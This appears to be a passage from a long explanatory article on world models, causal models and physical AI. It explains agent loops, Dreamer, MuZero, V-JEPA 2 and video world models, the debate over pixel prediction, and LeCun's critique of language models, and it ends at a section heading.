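# World models, causal models and physical AI: what they add to language models, and how their safety can be shown

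## What are world models, causal models and physical AI, and why are they proposed as alternatives to language models?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A causal model represents which things cause which others, so that its user can work out what changing one of them would do. Physical AI is AI that senses and acts through a machine in the physical world, such as a robot or a driverless car. Some researchers and companies now propose to build AI around these ideas and to rely less, or not at all, on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers create a language model mainly through next-token prediction, which means training it on a huge body of text to predict each token (roughly a word or part of one) from the tokens before it.

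Critics of that method say that text records little of what happens in physical events. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet picture database and co-founded World Labs, makes this argument in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). She writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, including how objects respond to force. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that a chatbot cannot pick up a coffee mug, because the task involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup. He also regards physical AI as more or less the continuation of what people used to call robotics.

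### Fetching a glass

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a glass from a crowded table. The glass is behind a water jug, next to a stack of plates. People arguing about world models often fail to distinguish between four abilities relevant to this task.

One kind of prediction is predicting the next token of a description. Given the words "the robot reached past the jug, its elbow caught the plates, and the glass", a language model assigns probabilities to "fell", "wobbled", "broke" and every other continuation. It can do this well without a camera or an arm. Its probabilities reflect how people write about scenes like this, and the sentence doesn't specify how far the robot's elbow sticks out.

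A world model predicts the state that will follow an action. Its input is the present situation plus a proposed motor command, such as moving the gripper twelve centimetres forward at table height. Its output is where the gripper, jug, plates and glass will be a moment later. A different command should yield a different prediction. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats this as the key distinction from a language model. It adds that a world model should predict the results even of actions it was not trained on.

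A model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. For example, glasses might have broken more often in the robot's training recordings when the arm moved slowly, because the human operators slowed down whenever a glass looked thin, and thin glasses break easily. Thinness is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without one affecting the other. If the recordings do not include thinness, a model may learn that slow movement goes with breakage. It will predict well on further recordings from the same operators, but a robot that speeds up because of those predictions will break more glasses. The robot needs an estimate of the chance of breakage under an intervention, that is, when something outside the usual pattern sets the speed. Causal researchers write the intervention as do(speed = fast) to distinguish it from observing that the speed was fast. They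 calculate such chances with structural causal models, which list the variables and give an equation for how each one depends on its causes.

Finally, the robot needs a policy, the rule or network that chooses motor commands based on what the robot has observed. A policy can use a world model to predict the result of several possible reaches, then choose the one predicted to leave the plates standing. Engineers can also train a policy without a world model by having a network copy human demonstrations directly. That network may fetch the glass reliably without containing a separate forecast about the plates that anyone could inspect. A world model can't control the robot without a policy, because even perfect predictions about the plates don't select a motor command.

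### The agent loop

A single piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process, connects prediction and action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses it to compare the many systems that go by the name of world model. It has these parts:

- The state, s, is the full situation at one moment, including the position, speed and weight of every object. The robot never sees all of it.
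- The observation, o, is what reaches the sensors. It depends on the state through a distribution p(o | s).
- The action, a, is what the robot does.
- The transition, p(s′ | s, a), is the probability that state s′ comes next if the robot takes action a in state s.
- The policy, π(a | h, g), is the probability of choosing action a given the task g and the history h of all observations and actions so far.

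The policy depends on the history because the latest camera frame is often not enough to choose an action. For example, when the robot's arm passes in front of the lens, it can hide a glass that is still on the table.

A robot in this position can keep a belief b(s), a probability for each state it might be in. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the rule for updating it in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). With slightly simpler symbols it reads:

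b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effect of the action. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the glass is full. It nudges the glass, which does not change the contents, and feels strong resistance. If a full glass gives that reading 80% of the time and an empty one 20%, the two weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaling them to add up to one gives a 0.8 chance that the glass is full. The robot can use this estimate to decide how carefully to lift the glass, even though the nudge did not bring it closer to the person who wanted it.

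Designers also define a reward, a number for each state and action that measures progress on the task. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, which for a general-purpose robot is averaged over many kitchens and errands. Zhu notes that choosing the reward is itself an engineering problem. For example, designers must decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one broken plate.

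In the strict sense, a world model is a learned approximation to p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. It is an approximation because nobody knows the true probabilities for a scene like a crowded table. Many designs, including the JEPA and Dreamer families, predict a latent state instead of the physical state. A latent state is a compact summary that the network learns and that engineers cannot read directly.

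The robot works in a closed loop, where each action changes both the table and what the robot observes next. Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford HAI, said in an interview with the institute that errors in this kind of system can injure people or destroy property, whereas a language model's errors mainly misinform. Safety engineers use three terms for the work of preventing such harm. Verification checks a system against its specification, for instance that the gripper never squeezes harder than a set force. Validation checks that the system does what people need in real use, for instance in kitchens with children and wet floors. Assurance means giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

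### Renderers, simulators and planners

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. Li calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. She points out that it covers a video model that generates attractive but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. She proposes sorting systems by which part of the agent loop they output.

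A renderer outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a scene that a user can move through in real time, is a renderer. If we asked a renderer for our table, it might produce a lovely video of a hand closing on the glass in which the fingers pass straight through a plate. A simulator outputs state, meaning shapes, positions and motions that are accurate enough for a program to compute with. World Labs' own Marble is a step toward a simulator, since it turns text, images or video into a three-dimensional scene and supplies the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs. A planner outputs actions. Li puts two kinds of robot model in this group. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that is built on a model trained on images and text and outputs motor commands. A world-action model predicts future video and the robot's actions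 together.

Li rates renderers as the most commercially mature and planners as the least. She writes that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in constrained laboratories, with few kinds of object and short tasks. Zhang and colleagues, including Li, make an exception in their brief for some driverless vehicles and warehouse robots that work reliably within set bounds. Li considers simulators the most consequential of the three because both appearances and the results of actions can be derived from an accurate account of geometry and dynamics, which neither renderers nor planners supply. Her company was building a simulator when she wrote that, but her reasoning does not depend on it.

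The Shanghai team objects that this scheme sorts outputs and leaves the internal model undefined. The same network could produce pixels, object positions or proposed actions, depending on how its user queries it. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 already comes close to this. In one mode it generates video, in another it predicts what follows from an action, and in a third it outputs actions along with the images they should lead to. Li's scheme gives Cosmos 3 three labels, but a buyer can't tell from them what the network has learned about plates and glasses. The team therefore adds a second axis, which it considers complementary to the first, for whether a system makes its predictions in pixels, in latent states or in explicit three-dimensional structure. Li would probably agree with much of this. In her essay, she describes the three categories as projections of one underlying understanding, and says that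 a model that understands how a cup sits on a table ought to be able to draw it, simulate a push and plan a grasp.

It is harder to say what should replace Li's scheme. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. That is rather loose, because almost any network that predicts well compresses something. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* later proposes a more usable test, in which the team would reserve the name for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes, and make predictions that someone can check. A video generator that loses track of the glass once the jug hides it would fail this test. So would a policy that only copies demonstrations, even though Li's scheme counts it as a planner and therefore a world model. Zhu's definition is broader and includes any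 learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. A language model might well qualify under that definition. ABC News quotes a shorter definition from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

### A short history

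The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions, as when an engineer thinks through a bridge before building it. AI researchers gave machines internal models in the 1960s, but for decades these systems worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules.

Learned models date from around 1990. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture used each real experience to improve both the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment. The agent then practised on transitions that the model generated. In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" to machine learning, for recurrent neural networks that predicted future states and were used to train an agent. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game, partly by practising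 in simulations generated by a neural network. In 2022, LeCun proposed a research programme for autonomous machines centred on a world model that predicts latent states instead of pixels.

Video generation has since brought the idea to a wider public. Google DeepMind introduced the first Genie in 2024 and Genie 3 in August 2025, and Waymo, the driverless-car company, adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate rare road events. Keeping a scene consistent remains difficult. According to Zhang and colleagues, Genie 3 could do so for only a few minutes at its release before objects began to shift or vanish. They suggest checking progress by moving an object, leaving the scene and coming back to see whether the object is still there.

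### Who is betting on world models in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in seed funding from backers including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung. It is primarily a research organisation and plans no saleable product for about five years.

Li and others founded World Labs in 2024, and it had raised roughly $1 billion when the chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist, and her researchers continue to work on models there.

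Smaller firms have also raised large sums. Odyssey raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026). Emulate, founded by former members of the Genie team, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). Google DeepMind and Nvidia fund their world models from much larger budgets, so there are no comparable figures for them. Nvidia's interest in the field extends beyond its own model, Cosmos, because it also invests in AMI Labs and works with the driverless-car company Wayve.

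These amounts are small compared with the trillions of dollars that ABC News says investors are committing to the leading language-model developers. They are also weak evidence about the technology. AMI Labs has no product on sale, and AMD had a reason to buy World Labs even if world models never overtake language models, because the purchase could help it design better chips for physical AI and compete with Nvidia.

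### Three meanings of "alternative"

An alternative to language models can mean a replacement, which is what LeCun has in mind. He considers language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). It can also mean an addition. One investor told Fortune (2026) to expect "many different types of models with many different philosophies and architectures", with no single large model dominating. Or it can mean something that engineers build on top of a language model. Vision-language-action models start from a network already trained on text and images, and Cosmos 3 joins a next-token predictor for reasoning to a second network that generates video and actions. In the kitchen, the language part of such a system would work out which glass "the one behind the jug" refers to, and other parts would predict and carry out the reach.

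A developer who wants a robot to cope with unfamiliar kitchens has good reason to start with existing text and video, because three-dimensional and robot data are scarce. Li writes that three-dimensional data with shapes and material properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can scrape robot trajectories from the web, and the Shanghai team does not expect robot fleets to produce manipulation data on the scale of the internet in the foreseeable future.

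Text may also teach models more about physical events than the contrast between words and the world suggests. It is full of actions and their results, and Zhu argues that models can learn dynamics from these through next-token prediction. For example, a model predicts the effect of an action when it completes the sentence "she pulled the tablecloth and the glasses", and infers an action from its effect when it reads that the glasses are on the floor and fills in what she did.

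The three meanings call for different evidence. Showing that a robot breaks fewer glasses with a world model than without one is enough to show that world models are a useful addition. To show that they can replace language models, researchers must also show that the robot loses no abilities when they remove its language model, including the ability to understand what a person asked for.

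## How is a world model learned, and how does a machine use it to act?

Most of the training data for a world model needs no human labels, because each recording already contains what the network must predict. Engineers give the network the frames up to some moment, usually with the action that followed, and adjust it until its prediction is close to what comes next in the recording. The main designs differ in which part of the future the network predicts. That choice largely determines what information the latent state keeps, and therefore which accidents a robot can foresee when it plans.

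### Latent state-space models: Dreamer

A latent state-space model compresses each observation into a latent state and learns how that state changes from step to step. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes the usual design as four functions:

- Memory, hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A recurrent network updates a running summary h from the last latent state z and the last action a.
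- Encoder, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This network produces the latent state from the summary and the new camera image x.
- Dynamics, ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). This network predicts the same latent state from the summary alone, without the image.
- Decoder, x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ). This network turns the latent state back into an image.

The sign ~ means that the program samples from a probability distribution, so two predictions from the same nudge can differ. The glass might tip over in one and slide in the other. The summary h lets the model keep track of the glass while the robot's arm hides it.

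Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind has led the development of this design in a series of agents called Dreamer. In the first three versions, the training loss is mainly the sum of the difference between the decoded image and the real one, the error in the predicted reward, and the gap between the dynamics network's prediction and the latent state that the encoder produces once the image arrives. When this last gap is small, the prediction can stand in for the encoder's output, so the model can run without a camera. The program feeds in an action, gets a predicted latent state, feeds in another action, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

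Dreamer's policy learns from these rollouts, a process researchers call training in imagination. A small output network, the reward head, scores each predicted step. A value head estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the value head estimated.

The third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Getting a diamond involves gathering wood, making progressively better tools and digging deep underground. To test what made the latent state useful, the researchers blocked either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from shaping it. They found that Dreamer depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

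Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained it in three phases:

1. They trained a compressor, the tokenizer, to restore video frames after they had hidden up to 90% of each image. They then froze it and trained a dynamics network to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
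2. They added a policy head and a reward head, which learned to predict what human players did and which rewards followed.
3. They improved the policy on rollouts. If a rollout earned more than the value head had estimated, its actions became more likely, and if it earned less, they became less likely. A penalty kept the policy close to the way the human players behaved.

Two details of this procedure reduce overly optimistic predictions. The dynamics network receives no information about the agent's task, so its predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not directly on the agent's goal. It also trains only on evenly sampled footage, while the policy gets extra clips of successful play. Training the dynamics network on those clips would make it predict success too often.

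Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language-action model they trained on the same dataset made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so 0.7% is poor, but no earlier agent had found one after learning from recordings alone. The policy did worse without the third phase, which is fairly direct evidence that practice inside the world model helped.

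Perhaps more important for robotics, the model needed action labels for only a small share of the recordings. With labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions achieved 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. This is encouraging because ordinary video is much easier to find than robot recordings with actions, but the result comes from a game with simple controls.

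Dreamer discards whatever its decoder can leave out with little increase in the loss. Because the loss is summed over pixels, a patterned tablecloth can add more to it than the thin rim of a glass.

### Value-equivalent models: MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, uses three networks and no decoder. The first turns recent observations, such as the position on a chessboard, into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a possible move, and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward. The third takes a latent state and outputs its value, meaning the total reward to expect from there, and a policy that lists the promising moves.

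During training, the program runs the model forward for a few steps and adds up the errors at each one:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target comes from how the game continued, and the policy target comes from a search through possible moves. Training on these targets does not require the latent state to resemble the board. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it only has to give the same rewards and values as the real environment. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible moves, using the model to score each branch. It reached top-level play in Go, chess and shogi without having the rules built in.

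This design discards everything that does not affect the reward. If designers reward a kitchen robot only for delivering glasses, its latent state need not represent the plates at all. A penalty for broken plates would fix that, but designers have to think beforehand of everything the robot could harm, including plates and pets. The model is also of little use for a different task. Oh sees the separation of how the world works from what the agent should achieve as a main advantage of world models, and a value-equivalent model gives up much of it.

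*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested TD-MPC2, a later model without a decoder that also plans with predicted rewards and values. The task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position in a simulation. After training on a fixed set of expert recordings, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of attempts, while the best model in the comparison reached 94%. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2's planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, and that the model predicted their effects wrongly. TD-MPC2 normally learns while it acts and can correct such errors, so the result shows a weakness in learning from recordings, not necessarily in the whole design.

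### Joint-embedding predictive architectures: V-JEPA 2

A JEPA keeps more than the reward but does not have to redraw the image. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known example, which they built at Meta. They take a video clip y and delete patches from it to get an incomplete clip x. An encoder E turns x into a set of vectors. A predictor P receives these vectors along with markers Δ for the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the vectors that belong there. The targets come from a second encoder, Ē, which processes the complete clip. The loss is

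L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The letters sg stand for "stop gradient", which means that training reduces these differences by changing only the prediction, not the target. The weights of Ē are a slowly moving average of the weights of E.

These precautions are there to prevent collapse, in which the encoder produces the same vector for every clip. The predictor could then always be right and the loss would be zero, but a full glass and a smashed one would have the same latent state. Stop-gradient and the moving average usually prevent this in practice. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists several other remedies. Contrastive methods push the vectors of different scenes apart. VICReg requires each number in the vector to vary across scenes, and penalizes numbers that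 duplicate each other. LeJEPA goes further and makes the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every direction. Some teams avoid the problem by using a frozen encoder that somebody else has trained.

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. This footage contains no robot commands, so at this stage the model can fill in a missing part of a video but cannot predict what a motor command would do. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. Each action consists of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The loss includes the error one step ahead and the error after two steps, with the second step predicted from the model's own output, because errors otherwise accumulate quickly. The recordings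 included failures, and the team used no rewards or success labels.

To give the robot a task, the team shows it an image of the desired result. The encoder turns this into a goal vector z_g, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions a₁ … a_T with the smallest distance

‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the gripper's current state and z is the encoded camera image. The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws random action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the ones with the smallest distances, centres a new bell curve on those and draws again. After several rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

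The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target. To move an object from one place to another, however, the researchers had to divide the task into stages for the robot with three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes when the planner had to generate pixels. This is still too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling glass.

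Several successors appeared in 2026. V-JEPA 2.1 improves the encoder, and LeWorldModel trains a small encoder and predictor together using LeJEPA's method for preventing collapse. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that keeps adjusting itself during use. It planned better than a frozen model after changes in lighting, object shape or how things moved. However, these adjustments mean that the model in use is no longer exactly the one engineers tested.

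### Generative video and 3D models: Genie 3, Cosmos 3 and Atlas

Generative models predict the observation itself. They receive text, images or earlier frames, usually with a control signal such as a key press, camera position or motor command, and output the frames that follow. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) explains that most of these models work on compressed frames rather than raw pixels. An autoencoder first learns to compress frames and restore them. The world model then predicts the next frames in compressed form, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into pictures.

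Many of these models use diffusion, which means that they learn to remove noise. Hafner and Yan's paper on Dreamer 4 gives a common version of the loss. The trainer mixes a clean frame x₁ with random noise x₀ in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and trains a network f to find the direction from the noise to the clean frame:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

loss = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions in small steps. The method is designed to keep nearly all of the visible scene. But the loss does not measure weight, friction or the glass hidden behind the jug, so the network learns about these only as far as they help it make the picture accurate.

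Hafner and colleagues could not include Google DeepMind's Genie 3 when they compared Dreamer 4 with other Minecraft models, because Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. A robot planner couldn't compare two grips on a glass this way, because both grips would be the same button press. Hafner and colleagues also wrote that models like Genie 3 struggled with the exact physics of objects and often needed many processors to run one scene.

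Nvidia's Cosmos 3 avoids that limit because it accepts robot actions as input. Assran and colleagues used an early version of Cosmos as their pixel-based comparison for V-JEPA 2, and they believed that nobody had reported controlling a robot with a Cosmos model before. Nvidia had trained that version on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times the minimum that Assran and colleagues give for V-JEPA 2.

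World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that takes text, images, video and 3D data, and gives each image a position in space. From these it generates explicit 3D output and up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user chooses. Given a single photo of a garden, Atlas reproduced the garden but invented the buildings around it. When World Labs added photos of the two houses, it got the whole scene right. Invented surroundings are fine in a film, but a robot's map needs to mark which parts are invented. Users mainly control the camera. Moving it can show what the table looks like from behind the jug, but not what happens when somebody pushes the jug. For robotics, World Labs proposes using Atlas to turn video of real places into simulations.

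### Three uses of a world model, with an example

Return to the robot that has to fetch a glass from behind a jug. Suppose its latent state consists of just two numbers, both in decimetres: the distance from the gripper to the glass, and how far the plates have moved. (V-JEPA 2-AC's has about 360,000 numbers per frame, and none of them comes with a label.) The current state is (3, 0) and the goal is (0, 0). The world model makes these predictions for three candidate actions:

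| Candidate action | Predicted state | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach straight past the jug | (0.2, 1.5) | 1.7 |
| Go around the jug | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| Move forward a little | (1.6, 0.0) | 1.6 |

A robot can use a world model to plan at run time. The planner picks the action whose predicted result is the smallest distance from the goal. Reaching straight ahead would bring the gripper closest to the glass, but the model predicts that the robot's elbow would push the plates 15 cm. The robot therefore starts to go around the jug, then takes a new picture and plans again. If the model had learned to ignore the plates' position, the distances would be 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, and the robot would reach straight into the plates. A planner also tends to choose actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

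Another use is to train a policy in imagination, before the robot moves. Suppose the reward head gives the three rollouts total rewards of 2, 6 and 3, and the value head had estimated 4. Only going around the jug beat the estimate of 4, so training makes that action more likely in similar situations and the other two less likely. The finished policy needs no search, so it can react quickly. A planner is slower, but it can take on a new goal without more training if given a new goal image.

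Engineers can also use a world model to evaluate a policy that they obtained some other way. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the results, and the engineers count how often the task succeeds. Scardecchia and Yang did this using a vision-language model to evaluate whether the robot in the generated video had completed its task. They then checked how well the scores agreed with tests on real robots. Scores that agree with real tests can help a team choose the better of two policies, but they do not give the rate of rare accidents. The method also needs images for the vision-language model to evaluate, which a JEPA without a decoder does not produce.

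### The dispute over predicting pixels

LeCun argues that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity. Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, give the example of a field of grass. A model that generates video has to place every blade, although the exact positions are unpredictable and no plan depends on them. A JEPA can ignore the grass and use its capacity to predict the path of a ball.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out which information a representation has lost. If engineers decode the kitchen robot's latent state and get a picture of a table without plates, they can see the problem before the robot acts. Some JEPA researchers have run the same check by training a decoder after the main model. Scardecchia and Yang collect the results, in which the decoded images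 had lost background texture, the orientation of the gripper in long rollouts, or the arrangement of objects in front of a still background. The loss of texture supports LeCun's argument, but the loss of orientation does not, since a robot needs to know the gripper's orientation to pick up a glass.

Experiments with cluttered scenes mostly favour latent prediction. Bonnie Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removed the pixel decoder from a world model and trained the model to match latent states to features of future observations. The resulting model performed as well as Dreamer in ordinary scenes, and much better when she added distracting objects or put natural video in the background. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports that latent prediction held up better when observations contained unpredictable content. According to its theory, a smaller latent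 state takes less data to learn but cannot represent as much.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to robotics. The team froze four published video encoders of the same size and gave each one the same kind of predictor and planner in a simulation where a robot arm opens drawers and closes doors. With clear images, the planner succeeded almost every time with the two V-JEPA encoders and failed in most episodes with the other two. When the team corrupted the images or covered parts of them, the planner succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, in 12 with VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos to text, and in 1 with VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels.

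This is strong evidence about encoders, but not quite about the whole dispute. Although the four encoders learned from different data, the original V-JEPA came close to V-JEPA 2 with about a tenth of the video, so the amount of data probably does not explain the gap. However, VideoMAEv2 fills in missing patches and is not a generator like Cosmos 3. Even with the best encoder, more than half of the episodes with degraded images failed.

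Scardecchia and Yang's own experiments suggest that developers do not have to choose. They trained encoders on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ)L_rec + λL_temp

L_rec is the reconstruction error, and L_temp is lower when the latent state is easier to predict from the previous state and the action. The first test used artificial observations of 102 numbers, of which two depended on the actions and 100 were noise. With reconstruction alone (λ = 0), the next latent state was as hard to predict as the raw observation. With the temporal loss alone (λ = 1), the latent state tracked the two useful numbers, but a decoder could not reconstruct the observation from it. With λ = 0.5, the decoder did nearly as well as with reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next latent state was almost 50 times lower.

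They then moved to video of real robots and also gave the decoder an earlier frame along with the latent state. In unfamiliar scenes and long rollouts, these world models had 15–24% lower image errors than standard models with the same training budget. The correlation between their scores for robot policies and the results of real tests was also higher, by up to 0.45. So LeCun seems to be right that reconstruction alone produces a poor latent state for prediction, but it doesn't follow that a world model should do without reconstruction.

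### What JEPA theory guarantees, and how brittle the models are

Two preprints from May 2026, both co-authored by LeCun, report progress on the JEPA approach. In the first, Klindt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind the images, such as the angles of a robot's joints, though possibly rotated. They also proved that a planner that measures distance to a goal finds the same plan with the recovered variables as with the true ones, because rotation doesn't change distances.

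The proof assumes that the true variables z are independent, follow a Gaussian distribution and change a little at each step:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar consecutive states are. LeJEPA makes the latent states of consecutive frames as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Now take any single number in the latent state, and let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the shares of its variation that depend on z in a linear, quadratic, cubic or more complicated way. Its correlation between one frame and the next is

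w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a number that depends purely linearly on the true variables has a correlation of 0.9, while one that depends purely quadratically on them has a correlation of only 0.81. Any distortion therefore increases the loss, so the best solution is an undistorted copy of the true variables. The researchers also proved that, among the worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones.

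Robots at work do not produce such data. When the researchers trained an encoder on random Gaussian poses of a simulated two-joint arm, its latent state explained 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, the figure never rose above 50%, because an arm pursuing a goal visits only some of its possible positions. The researchers suggest collecting data through something closer to random exploration, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than around breakable objects.

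The theorem also covers only the latent state, not the effect of actions on it. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) studies that effect and how the result depends on the range of actions in the training data. According to *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), accurate prediction does not guarantee that a JEPA has recovered the causal states behind what it observes without further assumptions.

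The second preprint, in which Maes and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, also compares three latent world models with a policy that copies expert demonstrations. On Push-T, planning with LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts and copying in 75%. On a task with a cube, DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder, succeeded in 86% of attempts, copying in 84%, and LeWorldModel in 72%. The world models did not reliably outperform the copying policy, even in conditions close to the training data.

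In a separate test on Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of unaltered episodes. Changing the colour of the background reduced this to 6%, and changing the shape of the block reduced it to 12%. Background colour has no effect on how the block moves, so the model had evidently not separated appearance from physics as cleanly as the argument for latent prediction suggests. The comparison included no model that generates pixels, so it is not evidence that pixel prediction works better.

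Maes and colleagues also looked at whether prediction error could serve as a warning of failure. They compared the errors in successful and failed attempts under four conditions, from familiar recordings to scenes with everything altered. The errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but within each condition, successes and failures had similar ranges of error. A low average prediction error alone therefore shows little about whether the robot will move the block or the glass to where it should go.

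## Do language models already contain a world model?

V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer learn from recordings of actions and their results. Developers do not normally train language models on such recordings, but the models may still learn from text how situations change. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If language models already contain a good world model, developers have less reason to build one separately.

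### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He was particularly critical of agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. He said almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous.

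LeCun gives more detailed reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He objects to predicting every detail, as he does with pixel prediction, but accepts that this objection matters less for words, because a program can give each possible next word a probability. He also argues that, unlike a planner with a world model, a pure language model does not search for actions that lead to a desired result. Some language systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but LeCun no longer considers these pure language models.

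LeCun's remaining reason is that experts write example answers for the system to learn from in the later stages of training, but they can never cover every question. A system can therefore seem very capable and then fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Dina reports that LeCun also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

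He had argued in 2022 that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, the probability that an answer of T tokens is still right is (1 − e)ᵀ. With e = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes errors are independent and the system cannot recover from them. A model can recover, for example, by running a program it wrote, reading the error message and fixing the faulty line. The argument is stronger for some physical tasks, because a robot can't undo a mistake such as breaking a glass.

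### The case that predicting text requires a model of its subject

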